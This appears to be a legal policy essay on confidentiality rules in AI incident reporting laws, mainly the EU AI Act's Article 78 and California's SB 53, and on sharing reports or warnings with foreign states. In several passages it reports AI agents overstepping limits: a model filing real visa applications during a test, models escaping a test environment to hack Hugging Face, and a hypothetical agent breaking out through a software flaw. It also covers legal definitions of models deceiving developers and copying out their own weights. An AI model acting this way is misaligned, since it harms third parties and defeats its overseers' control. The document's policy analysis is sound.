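# Confidentiality rules in AI incident reporting laws and the sharing of reports with foreign states

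## How an incident report could travel from a company to a foreign government

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build or sell AI systems to file an incident report with a public authority when one of those systems causes serious harm or, in some cases, only raises the risk of it. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes the basic arrangement, in which people who know of an incident tell an institution that oversees the product, and the institution can use the information to prevent a repeat.

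AI incident reporting laws protect reports from disclosure because a report can contain trade secrets (information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret) or details that would help an attacker. But a model trained in California also answers users in Lagos, and an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) can break into a computer on another continent. The authority that holds a report may therefore know of a danger that a foreign government would also want to know about. Whether the authority may share the report, or at least a warning, depends on the law's confidentiality clauses, which vary considerably.

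### The four steps

Information about a laboratory incident can reach another state in up to four steps. The company reports the incident, an authority holds the report, another domestic body may receive it, and a government notifies the other state.

The company first reports to the authority named in the law, and the report covers only events that meet the legal definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The EU's "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. California's "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, includes one kind of event that doesn't require anyone to be harmed,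 in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an event falls outside a law's definition of an incident, the company does not have to report it, so there is no mandatory report to which a confidentiality clause could apply. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody died, the department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic told the government voluntarily. The harm-based definitions would have fitted the event no better if the form had belonged to a foreign ministry. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster,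 reported in September 2026 that no general federal rule requires US companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour.

A company can also tell the foreign state directly, since confidentiality rules that bind officials do not ordinarily stop a company from disclosing its own secrets. Three US federal agencies recommended something close to this in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their voluntary practices include notifying every party whose systems an agent compromised and sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. Companies also warn each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the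 institute calls the details of its use unclear. A drawback of relying on companies is that they decide when to report. OpenAI told Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, by the count in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security firm.

Once the authority receives the report, its officials are the people who might disclose it. Journalists may request the report, litigants may try to obtain it, and other agencies may ask for a copy. Most of the confidentiality law discussed below applies at this stage.

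The authority that receives incident reports is often not the body that deals with other countries. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, for example, while the federal government conducts American foreign relations. A report may therefore first have to go to another body at the same or a higher level of government, such as a cybersecurity agency or a foreign ministry. Any transfer out of the receiving authority, whether domestic or foreign, is called onward sharing. Domestic transfers matter because the new holder applies its own rules. A report that left an emergency office without difficulty can be held up if the next agency classifies it.

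The last step is the interstate notification, in which one government tells another government or an international body about an incident. The sender might be a foreign ministry, a regulator writing to its counterpart, or an official using a dedicated line, such as the AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that warrant an exchange of information or some practical support ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). Applied to ten documented incidents, the criteria classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the alerts was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. Its actual harm was rated 2 to 3 on a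 five-level scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the vulnerability. A government that learned of a case like that would need to know that the vulnerability existed, but would have little need for the developer's whole file.

### Exempt is not the same as secret

Three kinds of legal provision get lumped together under "confidentiality", and most of the confusion about sharing abroad comes from treating them as one.

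A public-records exemption lets an authority refuse a request for a document from a member of the public. A secrecy duty forbids officials to disclose information, and breaching it often carries a penalty. A sharing gateway permits disclosure to named recipients despite a secrecy duty.

In a hypothetical case, a company in the country of Arden reports that one of its AI agents, during a test, used a previously unknown flaw in popular backup software to escape onto the open internet. Hospitals in neighbouring Belmar run the same software.

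If Arden's law contains only a public-records exemption, the authority can refuse a journalist's request for the report, but nothing in the exemption forbids disclosure. An Arden official who emails the report to Belmar's health ministry does not breach it. If the law instead imposes a secrecy duty, under which officials can be fined for disclosing what they learn from incident reports, the same email is an offence. The law could also add a gateway that lets officials share reports with foreign cybersecurity agencies whose governments have signed a confidentiality arrangement, which is an agreement to protect what they receive. If Belmar has signed, the official may send the report to its cybersecurity agency but still not to its health ministry, even though the ministry is responsible for the hospitals.

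Sharing a report may comply with that clause and still be unlawful. Another statute may protect the trade secrets in the report. The authority may also need a statutory power to share it, since public bodies in many legal systems can do only what legislation empowers them to do. And where a law lists the bodies that may receive a report, a lawyer can argue that the legislature meant to exclude all others. Unlike a prohibition, silence about foreign governments therefore leaves an official with a real argument on each side, though in practice a cautious official may well do nothing.

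Real laws combine these types. Article 78 of the EU AI Act contains both a secrecy duty and a gateway. California's section on incident reports, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, has a public-records exemption and a list of permitted recipients.

### The full report and the sanitised warning

A report's contents depend on who designed the form. Sidhu and colleagues found that a timeline, the systems involved, the cause and the impact appear in the European Commission's draft template and in the proposals of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The other contents differ. The Commission's template identifies the product by its database ID, serial number and software version. CSET would add fuller technical documentation, including model cards (developers' summaries of how a model works and performs) and datasheets.

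California's mandatory report is less detailed, with only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An explanation of the cause is more sensitive because it may reveal how a company trains its models or builds its safeguards. The technical detail behind that explanation is also sensitive. The October practices of the US agencies call for preserving model checkpoints, reasoning traces and the tool calls that a system rejected. A transcript of an agent breaking out of its test environment is excellent evidence for an investigator, but it is also close to a set of instructions for anyone who wants to repeat the escape.

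A sanitised warning is a notification that describes the hazard and the protective steps but omits trade secrets and details that could be exploited. The table compares it with the full report.

| Part of the full report | Why it may be sensitive | What a sanitised warning keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Rarely sensitive, though it can help the press identify the company | The period in which to look for damage |
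| Reason the event qualifies | Reveals the seriousness of the failure | The type of harm |
| Description | May name victims, staff or the method | The hazard, in a sentence or two |
| Cause | May reveal training methods or the design of safeguards | Only what the protective step requires |
| Technical detail | Logs, prompts and transcripts can be both valuable and exploitable | Signs by which a defender can recognise the problem |

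Arden's warning to Belmar might read: "AI agents can use a flaw in this backup software to reach outside networks. Take it offline until the maker issues a patch, and check your logs since 1 March for unexpected outgoing connections." The warning doesn't name a company or a model, or explain how to exploit the flaw.

Such a warning carries risks. A competent attacker can tell from the software's name where to look. There are also so few frontier developers that readers may guess which one is involved even if the warning doesn't name it. The recipient has to take the sender's word for the danger, and a hospital administrator may reasonably balk at shutting down backups because of two sentences from abroad.

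Sanitising a report removes most of the reasons for secrecy, but a legal duty of secrecy may still apply. That duty can cover the report as a document, or it can cover any information that officials obtain from it. Under the broader wording, even a harmless paraphrase is a disclosure.

However, according to Sidhu and colleagues, a company using the Commission's template first reports only what went wrong and the likely cause, and gives the definitive root cause in a final report. An official who drafts a warning in the first few days therefore has little of the most sensitive material to remove.

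### Reasons for confidentiality, and who pays for it

One argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candid reports. A good report says what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer. Companies that expect their reports to be used in court will write them more guardedly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems allow anonymous or confidential reports for this reason. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by making clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

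The evidence on how much companies would withhold if their reports could be passed to foreign governments is mostly by analogy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, says that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the lack of verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. It also gives a contrary example, European aviation law, which makes certain reports mandatory, removes identifying details and treats reporters non-punitively. The paper takes this as proof that a duty to report and protection for the reporter can coexist. If aviation is the better guide, then protection from blame keeps people candid, and a government can preserve that protection while sending the substance of a report abroad. AI firms may be a harder case than airlines, however, because the substance is often what they want to hide.

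The plainest reason to keep incident reports confidential is their commercial value, since a rival that learns how a company's safeguards work can avoid doing the research itself. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci accepts that publication can lead to reverse engineering and competitive harm, but he distinguishes it from disclosure to an authority that must itself keep the secret. He also argues that companies claim confidentiality too broadly, and that merely claiming it is often enough to delay a regulator. Gauci is a practising lawyer arguing for reform. The ruling he relies on most, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned one person's right to an explanation of a credit score. The EU's Court of Justice left it to authorities and courts, not the company, to weigh a trade-secret claim. The ruling does not settle what one state may tell another, but it weakens the idea that a company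 can decide the matter by marking information "confidential".

Security is the most serious reason to keep incident reports confidential from foreign governments. *Recital 167* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's statement of its purposes, lists public and national security among the interests that confidentiality protects, along with trade secrets and the integrity of legal proceedings. A foreign government may employ hackers, own a stake in a competitor, or leak the report. Letting such a government learn of an unpatched flaw is worse than not sharing it.

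However, a state may be exposed to an incident without knowing it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of its twenty jurisdictions impose no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. To learn of an incident, their governments depend on the company, the press, their own detection or a warning from abroad. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026, and by a TechRadar columnist's count, the behaviour reached an outside party in about half of them. His firm sells security, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but even a much lower share would leave plenty of outsiders to warn.

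The sending state can also lose by not sharing a report. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer sees the dangerous event, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see the harm that follows. Arden knows how the agent got out, but only Belmar's hospitals have evidence of what it did next. They will not connect the unusual activity in their server logs with a laboratory in Arden unless somebody tells them about the escape.

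The reasons for confidentiality weigh heavily against publishing a full report or sending one to a government that has promised nothing in return, but much less against sending a two-sentence warning to a state whose hospitals are at risk. A law that restricts the warning as tightly as the full report sacrifices a good deal of safety to keep rather little information secret.

### Three questions for each law

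The laws of the EU, the American states, the US federal government and China can all be sorted by the same questions:

1. Does the law forbid sharing abroad, authorise it, or not mention it? An exemption from public-records requests does not count as a prohibition, and silence does not count as permission.
2. Which recipients does it cover? A gateway for foreign regulators may be no use to a foreign cybersecurity agency, a health ministry or an international body, and a gateway that depends on a confidentiality arrangement is shut until someone signs one.
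3. Can a warning go where a report cannot? The answer turns on whether the clause protects the document or the information in it, and on whether the law makes separate provision for warnings.

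## The EU AI Act: sharing allowed only with regulators bound to confidentiality

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials who hold an incident report to protect its confidential contents, but lets them share these with a regulator in a third country (a state outside the Union) that has a confidentiality arrangement with the sender. Articles 73 and 55 determine whether a company has to file a report and which officials hold it.

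### Two reporting duties

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are used as safety components of regulated products or for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and running power and water networks. The provider, usually the company that markets the system under its own name, reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. This national regulator checks products and can order dangerous ones off the market. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended provision, requires the authority to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on it. If the incident breached fundamental-rights law, the authority also informs the national bodies that enforce those rights. Several offices may therefore know of an incident within days.

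The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redirected some of these reports to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office now receives reports about high-risk systems built by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they use, although national authorities keep some of these cases, including systems for critical infrastructure. It also receives reports about high-risk systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

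Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of these models must report incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

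The numbers come from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company may rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that hasn't signed the code must still report without undue delay and justify its own timing.

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
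| Widespread infringement (a serious incident that harms people's collective interests across several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The Article 73 periods run from the day the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, while the code's run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and sets no date for the complete one. The code calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published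 reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

The five-day row matters for the hypothetical escape in Arden if Arden is a member state and the agent has so far harmed nobody. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but states that the Act doesn't require reports of mere incidents. Article 73 applies only once serious harm follows. Under the code, however, an escape through a software flaw could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the AI Office would then receive a report within five days.

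Article 73 has a geographical gap too. The report goes to the member state "where that incident occurred", and if the provider doesn't know the exact location, the draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business. If a French company's system caused a fatal accident at a waterworks in Brazil run by a Brazilian utility, no member state would fit either description. The company could tell the French regulator anyway, but the text doesn't seem to require it. Reports to the AI Office are different, because neither the Omnibus provision on them nor Article 55 ties the recipient to the place of the harm.

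### What applies in October 2026

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed some of the rules on high-risk systems. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since August 2026.

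The reporting duty in Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. The postponed provisions include Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, which sets the rule for classifying a system as high-risk. A company can argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so there is nothing to report under Article 73. A regulator could answer that the legislature could have postponed Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, but didn't. The company's argument seems stronger, since the Act's list of definitions gives no other meaning for "high-risk AI system". Even after the new dates, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

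There is no such doubt about general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, their providers' duties, including incident reporting, took effect on 2 August 2025. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Office's full enforcement powers over new models, and August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

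Article 78's confidentiality duty has applied since 2 August 2025, when the first mandatory reporting requirements also took effect. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording. Holistic AI's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, a compliance firm's copy of the provision checked against the consolidated Act, describes it as unchanged since adoption.

### How far the secrecy duty reaches

Article 78(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify products) and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of "information and data" obtained in their work. They must do so in a way that protects, in particular, intellectual property and trade secrets; the effective implementation of the Act (its inspections and investigations, for instance); public and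 national security; the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings; and classified information.

Since the duty covers information as well as documents, an official can't avoid it by retyping a report's contents into an email. It is less certain how much of the information the duty covers. On a strict reading, everything officials learn from a report is confidential, including the fact that a hazard exists. On a narrower reading, officials must protect the listed interests when handling the information, and a disclosure that harms none of those interests is not a breach.

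The narrower reading better fits the words "in such a manner as to protect" and the way the Commission treats its own files. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations of general-purpose models and the proceedings that can end in fines for their providers. It forbids the Commission to disclose documents from those proceedings "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information", which implies that the rest of a document is not secret. In *Baumeister* (2018), where an investor sought access to a German financial supervisor's file, the Court of Justice similarly held that information does not become confidential merely because a supervised company gave it to the supervisor. Neither text concerns AI incident reports, but both make it harder to argue that a two-sentence warning is secret simply because its facts came from such a report.

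Some warnings would still affect a protected interest. Arden's message to Belmar leaves out the AI developer's secrets, but it names the backup software, whose maker may lose customers. It also reveals an unpatched flaw, which could affect public security, one of the five interests. An official could reasonably conclude that telling Belmar's hospitals to disconnect their backups protects security better than silence, but might still refuse to publish the warning on a website.

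Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. In the adopted text, "strictly necessary" restricts requests for data, although Gauci treats it as a test for disclosure. These rules can still affect what foreign states obtain. If Belmar asks for server logs that Arden's regulator doesn't need for its own work, the regulator has no obvious power to demand them from the company. If Belmar asks two years later, the regulator may already have deleted what it had.

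Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. The holder must consult the authority that supplied the information and the deployer before disclosing it if police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. The sentence is badly worded and could also be read as requiring consultation of the supplying authority in every case and of the deployer only in the police and border cases. Either way, the paragraph requires only consultation and gives the supplying authority no veto. Sensitive operational data from those police and border services may not be exchanged at all.

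### Professional secrecy, trade secrets and public access

Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so officials must also consult other laws. For Commission staff, the main rule is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids EU officials, even after they leave office, from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies and their business relations. The enforcement rules extend the same duty to outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model.

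Article 339 doesn't define professional secrecy. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), a dispute over how much of a cartel decision the Commission could publish, the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) required that only a limited number of people know the information, that its disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it or someone else, and that the threatened interest objectively deserve protection. A transcript showing how a developer's safeguards failed would often meet this test, but a line telling hospitals to check their logs probably wouldn't.

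Article 339 TFEU imposes a duty of secrecy and does not itself provide for sharing information. The Commission may still be able to rely on the sharing provision in Article 78 of the AI Act, since professional secrecy has never stopped EU institutions from exchanging information where legislation permits it. But a treaty ranks above a regulation, so a cautious lawyer would read that provision narrowly. National officials are instead bound by national law. In Germany, for example, an official who discloses a company's secret without authority commits a criminal offence.

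The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 mainly gives companies civil remedies against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. It does not affect rules that require or allow public authorities to disclose information that businesses have submitted to them. A transfer that satisfies Article 78 should therefore not be unlawful under the directive.

Article 78 also refers to Article 5 of that directive, which lists cases in which a company's claim must fail, including disclosure to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. A lawyer for Arden's regulator could argue that preventing deaths in Belmar is such an interest, and that Article 78's protection of trade secrets therefore does not apply. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it to email an entire report would be risky, because it answers only the trade-secret objection and the other four interests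 that Article 78 protects would still apply.

A company can also consent to the disclosure of its trade secrets, and disclosure with the holder's permission is not unlawful. A regulator that needs to share a report quickly might therefore do better to ask the developer for permission than to argue about Article 5. A company can't waive the protections for national security or criminal investigations, but in many incidents its trade secrets will be the main obstacle to sharing.

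Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The institutions must refuse when disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. They must also refuse when it would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Because these rules cover public requests for documents, they neither forbid nor authorise sending information to a foreign regulator. A foreign government has no right to documents under the regulation, which is of little practical use to it because a document that the Commission releases to one applicant is effectively public.

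### The gateway for foreign regulators

Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries. The single sentence contains five conditions:

1. The exchange must be necessary.
2. It must accord with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
3. The recipient must be a regulatory authority of a third country.
4. The sender must have concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement.
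5. The arrangement must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality.

The paragraph leaves open what the exchange must be necessary for. The natural answer is protecting people from a dangerous system, and the wording doesn't limit this to people in the Union. The necessity requirement also limits how much the sender can include. If Belmar's regulator can protect hospitals with the name of the software and a list of warning signs, it doesn't need the transcript of the escape.

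The condition about trade agreements can be read in two ways. It may require only that the exchange not break an agreement, such as a trade deal that restricts governments' access to source code. Or it may require that an international agreement provide for the exchange. The first reading is more plausible because paragraph 5 already requires a confidentiality arrangement, so under the second reading every exchange would need two agreements.

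The third condition excludes many of the offices a government would want to reach. The Act doesn't define "regulatory authority", but the ordinary meaning is a body that makes or enforces binding rules. A foreign ministry doesn't qualify because it conducts diplomacy. An intelligence service doesn't qualify either, even one with a cybersecurity branch, such as Britain's GCHQ. Belmar's health ministry might qualify if it licenses hospitals or medical products, though a lawyer could object that its regulatory job has nothing to do with AI.

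The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, and their staff would probably understand an incident report better than most regulators. But neither institute can order a company to change a product, so on the ordinary meaning of the Act's words, it does not allow sharing confidential reports with them, even though they could reproduce the failure. It does allow sharing with a consumer-protection agency that has no AI specialists. A foreign regulator could in principle pass the information to its own country's institute, but only if the confidentiality arrangement allowed that.

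Paragraph 5 doesn't cover international organisations either, because they are not authorities of a third country. The European Commission wants serious-incident reporting to align "wherever possible" with the OECD's common reporting framework, which would make European and foreign data easier to compare, but this alignment doesn't authorise anyone to send the OECD a confidential report. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, does allow the Commission to exchange information with international organisations, but only under an agreement with equivalent confidentiality rules. This may allow some market surveillance information to be shared outside paragraph 5.

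The fourth condition leaves unclear who has to sign. "The Commission and Member States" may exchange information with regulators of countries "with which they have concluded" arrangements. If Germany signs an arrangement with Japan, Spain has no clear right to use it. It is also unclear whether an arrangement between the Commission and Japan would let a German authority exchange information directly with a Japanese regulator. A multilateral arrangement could settle this by naming everyone entitled to use it.

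Article 78 sets no procedure for deciding whether a country's confidentiality protections are adequate, so senders have to judge for themselves. Under the EU's data-protection law, by contrast, the Commission can formally decide that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies across the Union can rely on that decision. Senders under Article 78 would need to know whether the recipient's public-records law could force the report's release, and whether its courts or intelligence services could demand a copy. If the report names victims or staff, the separate data-protection rules on transfers abroad also apply, which is a good reason to remove the names.

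Article 78 names no partner countries and does not require a public list of arrangements, so an outsider can't tell from the Act whether paragraph 5 allows sharing with a particular foreign regulator. General cooperation agreements are easier to find. In November 2024, the AI Office and Singapore's digital ministry signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety that covers information exchange and joint testing. Such an agreement satisfies paragraph 5 only if it also obliges both sides to protect confidential information adequately. Officials don't need that obligation to exchange evaluation methods and good practice.

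Existing arrangements are also limited by subject matter. The Commission and Canada agreed in 2018 to exchange information on dangerous consumer products, and the EU and the United States have an arrangement for medicines. Neither was written for frontier-model incidents. A regulator can't assume that a promise to protect a drug company's inspection file also covers an AI developer's transcripts, so it needs to check the scope clause before sharing a report.

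Timing may be the largest practical weakness. Companies have to report some incidents within two days, but paragraph 5 has no exception for emergencies. If Arden and Belmar have no arrangement on the day of the escape, they would have to negotiate one while the hospitals remained exposed, or Arden could share only information that isn't confidential.

The European Commission has a much more detailed procedure for showing confidential information to the lawyers of a company it proposes to fine. Under its enforcement rules, named outside lawyers and experts may see unredacted documents if they accept written terms restricting use and onward disclosure. The Commission can also require companies to mark what they consider confidential in a document. An arrangement with a foreign regulator could use both techniques. Marking would be especially useful if companies did it when they filed the report,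 because officials could then draft a warning without first arguing over which parts are confidential.

### Does paragraph 4 free warnings?

Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs don't affect any right or duty of the Commission, member states and their authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The paragraph doesn't specify whether this means cooperation only between member states or also with countries outside the EU.

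On the broad reading, officials may warn anyone, including a foreign government. The text sets no geographical limit on warnings, though the drafters could have written one, since they refer to "third countries" in the next paragraph. Paragraph 4 also mentions warnings separately from exchanges of information, and paragraph 5 doesn't mention warnings. This suggests that paragraph 5 governs the sharing of confidential files, while warnings may go wherever they are needed. Software hazards can cross the Union's border, and it would be strange for a safety law to block a warning that reveals no trade secrets.

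On the narrow reading, "cross-border cooperation" means cooperation between member states. Recital 167 refers to cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" and mentions no other countries. Paragraph 5 also supports this reading, because its five conditions would be pointless if paragraph 4 already let officials send confidential information to any foreign government by calling it a warning.

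As a saving clause, paragraph 4 only preserves rights and obligations that exist elsewhere. A treaty could create such an obligation, as the convention on early notification does for nuclear accidents. Without such a treaty, Arden's official still needs to find a legal power to write to Belmar.

Several legal powers might allow authorities to warn people abroad. Regulation 2019/1020 requires market surveillance authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting end users, while respecting business secrecy. The Omnibus applies that rule to the AI Office when it supervises AI systems, and gives it the regulation's powers to order corrective action, including warnings to users at risk. A public warning also reaches foreign hospitals. National cybersecurity agencies may have their own powers to alert foreign counterparts, and the EU treaties leave national security to the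 member states. The Commission represents the Union externally in most matters outside foreign and security policy.

The power is harder to locate for Article 55 reports, which matter most in 2026. These reports concern general-purpose models, whereas the provisions that the Omnibus added concern the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. For these reports, the Commission would probably have to rely on its general role in external relations, which is a weaker basis than a clause about warnings. Another Omnibus provision, Article 75a(8), limits information collected under that article, which the AI Office obtains through its investigations of systems, to "the purpose of this Regulation". Incident reports arrive under other provisions, so the limit shouldn't apply to them, but it could apply to evidence that the AI Office gathers while following one up.

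The best interpretation lies between the two readings. Paragraph 4 protects sending a warning to a third country if the sender has the power to issue it and it contains no confidential information. If the warning includes a trade secret or other protected detail, the conditions of paragraph 5 apply. This interpretation gives both paragraphs effect. It also fits the narrower view of the secrecy duty, under which a warning stripped of confidential details discloses nothing that paragraph 1 protects. An official who takes the strict view of paragraph 1 and the narrow view of paragraph 4 would instead treat even the two-sentence warning as forbidden without an arrangement. The text doesn't rule that out, and officials who risk prosecution tend to prefer the safer reading.

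A few lines of official guidance would therefore help. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft describes reporting as an "early warning system" for market surveillance authorities and explains what companies must report to them. It expressly excludes general-purpose models, so a final version with the same scope would give the AI Office no guidance on the reports it already receives.

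### The Cyber Resilience Act's looser clause

The EU wrote a similar clause into the Cyber Resilience Act, its 2024 law on the security of hardware and software. The clause, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the Commission and member states exchange "sensitive information" with "relevant authorities" of third countries. They still need an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, but unlike under the AI Act, the recipient doesn't have to be a regulator and there is no condition about trade agreements. A foreign cybersecurity agency would qualify, and an intelligence service responsible for cyber defence might too, which will worry some companies.

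The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter than the AI Act about information that market surveillance authorities exchange in confidence, with each other or with the Commission. Such information may not be disclosed without the *prior agreement* of the authority that supplied it, whereas the AI Act requires only consultation, and arguably only in police and border cases. If Arden's regulator had obtained its information from a neighbour, the neighbour could block disclosure under the Cyber Resilience Act but could only object under the AI Act. Both laws contain the saving for warnings, but only the AI Act includes the words "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Supporters of the broad reading can argue that the extra words must add something, but cooperation between France and Germany is also cross-border, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

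One event can fall under both laws. The AI developer reports the escape to the AI Office, while the maker of the backup software may have to tell cybersecurity authorities that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. The software maker's duty applies only if a "malicious actor" used the flaw, and lawyers could dispute whether a runaway test agent is one. If the duty applies, the cybersecurity authorities would hold the information Belmar needs most, and the sharing clause would let them give it to Belmar's cybersecurity agency.

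Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, the duty to report exploited flaws starts on 11 September 2026, but the confidentiality clause applies only from 11 December 2027. For the fifteen months in between, officials who want to send those reports abroad have to rely on the general rules on professional secrecy and any provisions in their own national laws that allow sharing.

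## California's SB 53: a list of recipients with no foreign government on it

California's SB 53 lets state officials send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign government or international body. But unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep incident reports secret, so it neither permits officials to warn another country nor expressly forbids it. The main provision is section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, in force since 1 January 2026.

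### What companies must report

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
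2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

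These definitions do not require the harm to occur in California. A death in one of Belmar's hospitals would count as much as one in Sacramento, so SB 53 avoids the geographical gap in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. But the threshold is high. If the AI company in the Arden case were Californian and its agent had escaped without hurting anyone, only the fourth category could apply, and only if the agent had deceived the company.

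In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An official of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

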